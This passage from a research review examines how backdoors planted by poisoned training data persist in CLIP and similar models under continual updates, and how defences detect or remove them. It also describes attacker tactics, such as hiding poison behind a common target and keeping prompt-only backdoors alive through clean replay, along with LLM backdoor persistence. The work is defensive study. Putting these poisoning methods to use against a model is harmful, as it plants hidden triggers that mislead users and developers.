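Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treat a backdoor as a direction in the space of a model's weights. They take the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and briefly train a copy on triggered images paired with the target, which gives $\theta_{b+}$. The difference between the two sets of weights is called a task vector. Subtracting it should weaken the backdoor:

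$$\hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha(\theta_{b+}-\theta_b)$$

A small validation set determines $\alpha$, which controls how much to subtract.

In a test with a known trigger and 1,500 triggered image-caption pairs, this method cut a patch attack's success rate from 84.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.7% to 59.3%. If the trigger is unknown, the method first reconstructs one with DECREE, a detector that searches for a small pattern that gives different images similar embeddings. This worked for three of the four attacks but not for BadCLIP, which DECREE does not detect.

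An update's weight change is also a difference between two models, so a developer might consider subtracting that instead. For the latest update, the result is simply the previous checkpoint:

$$\theta_t-(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})=\theta_{t-1}$$

This removes any backdoor the update introduced, but also everything useful the model learned from the update. Abdelraheem and colleagues measured clean accuracy before training on a poisoned dataset, after it, and after subtracting only the trigger's task vector. The table gives their patch-attack results, and the last column is calculated from those results.

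| Dataset | Before training | After training | After subtracting the trigger vector | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 56% |

Undoing the whole training run would have lost all the accuracy it had added. Subtracting only the trigger vector kept more than half of that gain, but the share lost was larger than the paper's headline figure of 96% retained accuracy suggests. These experiments used labelled images, 3% of them poisoned, so the share lost could be different with web captions.

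If the poison arrived in an older update, a developer could try to remove just that update's change. With five updates and poison in the third, the calculation is

$$\theta_5-(\theta_3-\theta_2)=\theta_2+(\theta_4-\theta_3)+(\theta_5-\theta_4)$$

The formula keeps the changes from the fourth and fifth updates, but the model learned them while starting from weights that included the third. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test whether these later changes would still work with the third update removed. They found that a trigger vector from one model could repair another. A vector from a model trained on ImageNet cut the success rate of a patch attack on a SUN397 model from 91.2% to 1.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3%. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, but checkpoints separated by several large updates may be less compatible.

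A developer could also build the trigger vector from poisoned pairs that a filter has caught. If the filter has caught clean pairs too, subtracting the vector could also remove useful knowledge.

### Checks before release and during use

Repairs reduce accuracy, so it helps to know whether a checkpoint needs one. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, which scans a finished model without its training data. It detects triggers in text but not in images. In a backdoored text encoder, the trigger word strongly influences the vectors of the other words in a caption, making them unusually similar. AMDET searches for an extra vector that produces this effect.

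In tests on 3,600 models, some with backdoors and some fine-tuned on clean data, AMDET had an F1 score of 89.9%. This score combines the share of backdoored models caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, AMDET would miss about one in ten backdoored models, and about one in ten of its alarms would be false. Each scan took about five minutes on one RTX 4090.

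AMDET also found features in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like backdoors, although nobody is known to have planted them. It needs an extra step to exclude these features. When a model is trained continually, the developer could compare scans of successive checkpoints and focus mainly on features that appeared after the latest update.

InverTune's search for a backdoor's target might serve as a check for image triggers. Sun and colleagues found that in a clean model, the most common wrong category changed from run to run. They suggest using this difference between clean and backdoored models for detection, but did not measure how accurate such a detector would be.

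After release, a developer can also check each incoming image for a backdoor trigger. *Test-time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to do this for CLIP. The method alters the wording of category descriptions and measures how much their similarity to the image changes. The similarity changes less when the image contains a trigger. The check doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on the images it lets through.

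Such a check can fail if the attacker has prepared for it. SentiNet, which also examines individual images, barely weakened the latent attack that Guo and colleagues tested on small classifiers.

False alarms are also a problem because triggered images are likely to be rare. If one image in a million contains a trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered image.

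### Repairing after every update

Singh and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker poisons a model again after it has been repaired. They used PAR for both repairs, and the backdoor trigger was an overlay of stripes.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 58.6% | 98.6% |
| After first repair | 53.5% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned again | 53.7% | 98.0% |
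| After second repair | 48.2% | 0.1% |

The accuracy losses accumulated over successive repairs. Each repair lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and the training between repairs restored only 0.2 points, even though 99.5% of the pairs in the standard poisoning set-up are clean. That training covered about 400,000 pairs, so a much larger update at a higher learning rate might restore more.

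Two rounds of InverTune on a model with four backdoors reduced accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4% and then to 54.8%. The model was not updated between the rounds, so this measures the effect of repeated repair but not of a full cycle of update and repair.

Repairing every checkpoint as a precaution would reduce performance much less with InverTune than with PAR. On models without a backdoor, InverTune lowered performance by about 0.6 percentage points and PAR lowered it by 5.3. A developer could keep these losses from compounding by releasing a repaired copy and continuing to train the unrepaired checkpoint. But any backdoor would then remain in the checkpoint used for later updates, and new poisoned data could strengthen it.

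The cycle also shows that new poisoned data can restore a backdoor after a successful repair. However, the amount used was large enough to implant a backdoor in a clean model, so the result doesn't show that repaired models are easier to attack. None of these experiments tests whether a much smaller amount, or further training on clean data alone, could restore the backdoor.

GARD's results suggest that very few poisoned images can preserve an existing backdoor during a repair. When none of the 20,000 images used for repair was poisoned, BadCLIP's success rate afterwards was 0.8%. It was 19.0% with one poisoned image, 68.7% with two and 98.8% with 20. Replaying poisoned pairs might have a similar effect, although the 15 replayed per update in the earlier example were spread among 3 million.

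The published tests also don't measure whether a fixed clean set preserves subjects learned in recent updates. PAR moves all the embeddings and then restores accuracy using only the clean set, so the model may be especially likely to forget a new phone that is missing from that set. An experiment with computer-generated images suggests that the choice of clean data matters. Singh and colleagues used PAR on a ViT-B/32 model with a backdoor triggered by a striped patch. After repair, ImageNet accuracy was 50.0% with generated image-caption pairs and 54.4% with real ones. The backdoor still worked on 15.9% of images with generated pairs and 50.1% with real ones. Retrieval was slightly better with the generated pairs, at 71.0% against 69.5%.

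The clean set doesn't need to include images of the attacker's target. GARD cut BadCLIP's success rate to 0.03% even without them. But to protect new subjects, the developer would probably have to add recent images, and the web crawl that supplies them may be poisoned. Checking 20,000 images by hand at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours.

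## Defences designed for continual learning

Most of the experiments behind the filters and repairs covered so far involve a single round of training. Two studies instead assume a sequence of tasks in which poison can keep arriving. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for image classifiers, and *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of when a defence can succeed. Neither study uses CLIP or captions.

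### Cleaning each task before learning it

Lin and colleagues assume that every task may contain poisoned images and that the developer no longer has data from earlier tasks. Their image encoder, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, stays frozen throughout. For each task, they add an expert, a small module with about half a million weights that includes a classifier for the new classes. They freeze the expert after training it, so poisoned images in later tasks can't change it. Freezing would also preserve any backdoor the expert had learned, so the data has to be clean before training.

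The first check concerns labels. If an image's label isn't one of the classes in the current task, the image is suspicious. The defence then divides the images in each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. With $u(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$, scaled to length 1, k-means looks for the two centres $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x\min\left(\lVert u(x)-\mu_a\rVert^2,\ \lVert u(x)-\mu_b\rVert^2\right)$$

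The defence keeps the more spread-out group and marks the more compact one as suspicious. This assumes that images with the same trigger have more similar embeddings than clean images do.

K-means splits a class in two even if nothing is wrong with it, so Lin and colleagues leave some classes whole. They keep every image in a class if the smaller group makes up more than 35% of it and the class has at most 1.5 times the median number of images. An even split probably reflects two ordinary kinds of image, such as passenger jets and propeller planes. They also keep a class whole if it has fewer than ten images or the clustering fails.

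Suppose a task has 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 5,000 of cars. An attacker adds a patch to 500 of them at random and labels all 500 "aeroplane". The aeroplane class now contains about 5,250 images, about 250 of which show cars. If k-means separated exactly the 500 patched images, they would form the smaller group, with 9.5% of the class. The defence would mark whichever group was more compact.

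### Recovering images and choosing an expert

Some suspicious images are clean, and others would be useful with the right label. The defence trains the new expert on the accepted images for five passes, then classifies each suspicious image with all the experts and uses the most confident prediction as its new label. It accepts the new label only if the image would change the classifier's weights in nearly the same direction as a typical image of that class. The relabelled images that pass this test join the training data for one more pass.

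For this last check, Lin and colleagues calculate a "gradient discrepancy", which is one minus the cosine similarity between the gradients for the image and for the typical example. It is simpler than it sounds. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the classifier and $p_y$ the probability that the classifier assigns to the new label $y$. The gradient for that label's weights is

$$\nabla_{W_y}L=(p_y-1)\,h$$

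The factor $p_y-1$ is negative for both the image and the typical example, so it changes the length of each gradient but not the angle between them. The cosine similarity of the gradients therefore equals that of the two input vectors. The check measures whether the image resembles others in its new class, and comparing CLIP embeddings could show the same thing without gradients.

At test time, the system has to choose an expert for each image without a label showing which task the image belongs to. The defence stores the average embedding of each class and picks the expert with the class average closest to the image's embedding. These embeddings come from the frozen encoder, which has not learned the trigger. Choosing the most confident expert would be risky, because a trigger can make a backdoored expert extremely confident.

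### Results on three image datasets

Lin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks, CIFAR-100 into ten and Tiny-ImageNet into 20, and poisoned 5% of the images in each infected task. They used a white patch, Guo and colleagues' latent attack, and CBACL, which blends a pattern into the image and pulls the embeddings of triggered images together.

They compared their defence with 11 other methods: five ordinary continual-learning methods, two defences against images altered at test time, and four backdoor defences. GEM, a replay method that adjusts each update to avoid interfering with earlier tasks, was the most accurate of the 11 on clean data.

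| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy, new defence | Attack success, new defence | Accuracy, GEM | Attack success, GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 99.1% | 0.37% | 93.7% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 99.0% | 0.31% | 94.1% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CBACL | 99.2% | 0.51% | 95.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 90.9% | 0.07% | 75.3% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent | 92.2% | 0.12% | 73.5% | 14.5% |
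| CIFAR-100 | CBACL | 91.5% | 0.45% | 75.3% | 1.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Patch | 91.2% | 0.15% | 81.3% | 2.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Latent | 92.1% | 1.20% | 67.6% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CBACL | 91.8% | 0.50% | 81.3% | 3.6% |

The defence kept attack success very low, but some of the attacks were weak even without it. On CIFAR-100, the patch worked on only 2.5% of images with GEM and 0.8% with ER-ACE, another replay method, though neither protects against backdoors. The success rates are also averages over all the tasks, so 1.20% over 20 tasks could mean that the attack worked on 24% of images in one task and none in the others.

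The new defence had an advantage in the comparison because it trained for six passes per task, while the others trained for one. Each result comes from a single run, and some figures for the other methods look wrong. For example, ordinary fine-tuning reaches 39.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after training on clean data but 74.4% after training on patch-poisoned data. RGAN, one of the backdoor defences, has the same accuracy and the same attack success for two different attacks on two datasets.

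A more reliable experiment, with three runs per setting, removed parts of the defence in turn. It used the patch attack on CIFAR-100.

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 91.2% | 0.08% |
| Without relabelling | 91.4% | 0.14% |
| Without any cleaning steps | 89.9% | 27.5% |
| Without separate experts | 35.0% | 0.10% |

Cleaning the data stopped the attack, and the separate experts prevented forgetting. Relabelling made no clear difference, but in another experiment, which added the parts one at a time, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. At that stage the defence still chose the most confident expert, so choosing experts by class averages may make relabelling unnecessary. Switching to class averages lowered attack success from 1.47% to 0.07%.

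### What would have to change for captions

The label check may account for much of the defence's success. In a diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, the attacker's target was always class 0, which belongs to the first task. In the other four tasks, any image labelled as class 0 is out of place, so the defence can detect poisoned images from their labels alone. If the main experiments also used one fixed target, their results are weaker evidence for the clustering. CLIP training has no such check because web captions can name anything.

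| Step | What it relies on | Possible replacement for captions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label check | A list of classes in the task | None | Any subject can appear in any update |
| Clustering | One label per image | Groups of captions with similar embeddings | Poisoned images may be the more scattered group |
| Relabelling | A fixed set of labels | A caption from a similar image or a captioning model | New subjects may get old names |
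| Choosing an expert | Class averages from a frozen encoder | Averages for groups of images | The averages go out of date if the encoder changes |

Clustering could even remove the wrong images. Suppose a developer groups pairs with captions about bananas. The clean images show bananas, while the poisoned ones show a street, a plate of food and a horse. An encoder that has not learned the trigger would give the bananas similar embeddings and scatter the poisoned images. The rule of keeping the more spread-out cluster would then discard the bananas and keep the poisoned images. The rule would work as intended only if the encoder already grouped images by the trigger.

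K-means also needs the poison to be a substantial part of its group. If a share $p$ of the images is poisoned and the average clean and poisoned embeddings are a distance $\Delta$ apart, separating them reduces the average squared distance to the centres by

$$p(1-p)\Delta^2$$

With 300 poisoned pairs and 1,000 clean ones about bananas, the reduction is $0.18\Delta^2$. With the same 300 among 100,000 clean pairs about dogs, it is only $0.003\Delta^2$, and k-means would probably achieve a larger reduction by separating large dogs from small ones. An attacker could therefore hide poison by choosing a common target. Lin and colleagues offer a proof that clustering separates clean from poisoned images, but they calculate the two centres as if the images were already separated correctly.

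Experts trained on different updates would also have to produce image embeddings that are compatible with each other and with the text encoder, because CLIP must be able to compare an image with any caption. A classifier doesn't have this problem, since it only has to output one label per image.

### When no defence can guarantee success

Hu and Duan treat each update as a round in a game. The attacker alters the training data to do as much damage as possible, with a budget $M$ that limits the size of the changes. The developer tries to minimise the damage by choosing how strongly to hold the new weights near the old ones:

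$$w_t=\arg\min_w\left[L_t(w)+\tfrac12(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t(w-w_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss on the new data, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the penalty for changing the weights in each direction. Elastic weight consolidation is a method of this kind. Damage is measured by excess risk, the model's total loss on clean data from all tasks minus the lowest loss that any single model could achieve.

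The main limit follows from a very simple model that estimates one number, $w^*$. Each task supplies a measurement with random noise $\varepsilon_t$, and the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement. If the developer keeps a fraction $c_t$ of the old estimate, the new error is

$$w_t-w^*=c_t(w_{t-1}-w^*)+(1-c_t)(\varepsilon_t+\Delta)$$

Suppose the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2 each time. A developer who keeps learning ends up with an average estimate of 12. One who holds the weights in place avoids the attack but never corrects the initial error. No choice of $c_t$ reliably leads to 10, because the poisoned data looks just like clean data about a true value of 12.

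Random noise with no consistent direction is easier to handle because it tends to cancel out. But averaging over $T$ tasks reduces its variance by at most a factor of $T$, so the error never disappears if the attacker's budget grows at least as fast as $T$.

| Tasks poisoned | Budget per attack | Consistent direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No guarantee |
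| A constant share | Grows with the number of tasks | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Grows with the number of tasks | Yes or no | Error falls to zero with a check between tasks |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Error falls to zero, faster with an adjusted penalty |

"No guarantee" means that there are problems on which every method of this type fails. It does not mean that every attack succeeds, and the claim does not apply to defences that inspect individual examples or use a trusted outside source.

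### Checking one update against the next

For attacks on a few tasks, Hu and Duan propose a score that compares the last two changes in the weights. A large change could mean that the new data is poisoned, or that clean data is correcting damage from an earlier attack. The score removes the influence of everything before the last two tasks, so a sudden peak suggests that one of those two was poisoned. The developer then returns to the checkpoint before both updates. If $K$ of $T$ tasks are poisoned, the remaining excess risk is at most proportional to $K^2/T$.

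The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. The check detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without poison. Discarding two updates after an alarm removes little of the training in a sequence of 100, but it could remove more than a quarter in a stream of seven large updates, as in the biggest TiC-CLIP dataset.

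The check would also need simplifying for CLIP. Its full form stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights, or more than 20 quadrillion for an image encoder with 86 million weights. A cruder version stores an amount proportional to $p$.

If a constant share of tasks contains limited noise, discarding updates would leave too little to learn from. Hu and Duan instead increase the penalty in the directions where noise would do the most damage. In their experiments, this beat both elastic weight consolidation and the replay method iCaRL. iCaRL did better than elastic weight consolidation when attacks were rare, because its stored examples were clean, but worse when attacks were frequent.

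The guarantees for both defences apply to linear regression in which every task has the same true weights and the attacker changes only the labels. The experiments went beyond linear regression by testing a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The guarantees don't apply to CLIP, because it learns from a contrastive loss and the subjects in its training data change over time.

### Why excess risk can miss a backdoor

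Excess risk measures errors on ordinary data, where a backdoor has almost no effect. If one image in a million carries the trigger, a backdoor that works every time adds at most one error per million images. The BadCLIP++ attack from Liang and colleagues, for example, barely lowered clean accuracy. An attack can also cause high excess risk without creating a trigger.

The proof that the weights approach their true values under the check between tasks doesn't rule out backdoors. It requires each direction in the data to appear in a steady share of tasks, and a trigger doesn't meet that condition because clean images almost never contain it.

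Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting a poisoned task from the weight change it produces. Their attack corrupts nearly all the images in a class, which should be much easier to notice than a small backdoor. The check looks for an unusually large change in the weights, and a few hundred poisoned pairs among millions may not cause one.

### Leaving CLIP frozen

A developer can keep new poison out of CLIP's encoders by never updating them. Thengane, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *CLIP Model is an Efficient Continual Learner*, although not as a defence. When new classes arrived, they only added captions for them. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was 66.7% whether the classes arrived in 10, 20 or 50 steps. The accuracy of DyTox+, which trained at each step, fell from 62.3% with 10 steps to 51.1% with 50.

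A frozen CLIP model keeps what it learned in its original training but doesn't learn from new data. It can recognise a new class only if that training covered the subject well enough, and the TiC-CLIP experiments showed that OpenAI's older models did worse on new web data.

Small additions outside the encoders can recover some of this ability. In *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) present BETA, which learns a text vector for each class and leaves CLIP unchanged. It has only 50,000 trainable weights. After training on ten labelled datasets in sequence, it reached an average accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 61.0% for CLIP alone. However, the new vectors can reduce accuracy on other subjects. Before BETA had trained on the dataset of food photographs, its average accuracy on them was 76.2%, compared with 85.3% for CLIP alone.

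The additions are also a place for new poison to act. Suppose a system compares an image embedding $f(x)$ with text vectors for "banana" and "street", $v_b$ and $v_s$, all of length 1. It chooses "banana" when

$$f(x)\cdot(v_b-v_s)>0$$

Poisoned training data can change the text vectors but not the frozen encoder $f$. If the trigger barely moves an image's embedding, no choice of text vectors can reliably separate street images with the trigger from those without it. An attacker therefore needs a trigger or natural feature that already affects the encoder's output strongly, and can look for one using a public copy of CLIP.

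Many continual-learning methods for CLIP train prompts or small adapters around frozen encoders, as *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can put a backdoor in the prompts alone. The attack changes only the labels of images that satisfy a chosen rule, and worked about as well as an earlier attack designed for CLIP prompts.

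A developer can look for these backdoors with *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. When the attacker trained the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, the reconstructed triggers were about 20% less successful on average.

A frozen encoder also keeps any backdoor it had at the start, and training a classifier on top of it may not help. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attacker modifying CLIP's image encoder before sharing it, and the backdoor worked in both zero-shot and trained classifiers.

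Experiments with language models suggest that freezing only some of the weights can have the same drawback. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* took a model with a backdoor in sentiment classification and trained it further on code and mathematics. The table shows the effect on the original task.

| Further training | Accuracy on sentiment | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
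| All weights, new data only | 81% | 67% |
| All weights, with replay of clean sentiment data | 87.8% | 100% |
| Some weights frozen | Largely preserved | 100% |

The replayed data was clean, so replay can help a backdoor survive even without more poisoned data. It is unknown whether the same happens in CLIP, but a developer shouldn't assume that a clean replay memory will weaken an old backdoor.

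### What researchers have tested on CLIP

No published study appears to test a defence on a CLIP model updated repeatedly with image-caption data that contains planted poison. Several come close, including *Continual Retinal Vision-Language Pre-training upon Incremental Imaging Modalities* (2025), which trains a CLIP-like model on three kinds of eye scan and their accompanying text, one kind at a time.

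| Study | CLIP | Image-caption data | Successive updates | Planted poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One | Yes |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | One round of training | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Two rounds of poisoning and repair | Yes |
| Garg and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Four to seven | No |
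| *Continual Retinal Vision-Language Pre-training* | Similar model | Yes | Three | No |
| Thengane and colleagues | Yes, frozen | No, class labels | Up to 50 steps | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No | No, class labels | Five to 20 tasks | Yes |
| Hu and Duan | No | No, class labels | 100 tasks | Yes |

Bansal and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's CLIP in a single update, then repaired the model with CleanCLIP and 250,000 clean image-caption pairs. The repair lowered attack success from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. Abdelraheem and colleagues used the same amount of poisoned data, then subtracted the backdoor from the weights. Both experiments stopped after the repair, so they don't show how training on another batch of captions would affect the repaired model.

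Singh and colleagues came closest to meeting all four conditions, but they did not test their repaired model as it trained on a stream of newly collected captions. Their experiment had no replay archive that might still contain old poisoned data, and no new subjects that a repair might make the model forget.

The missing experiment would also need defences suited to it. *Attack on Prompt* acknowledges that some of the defences it tried may not be the best choice for continual learning. Lin and colleagues list multimodal models, and streams without known task boundaries, as future work.
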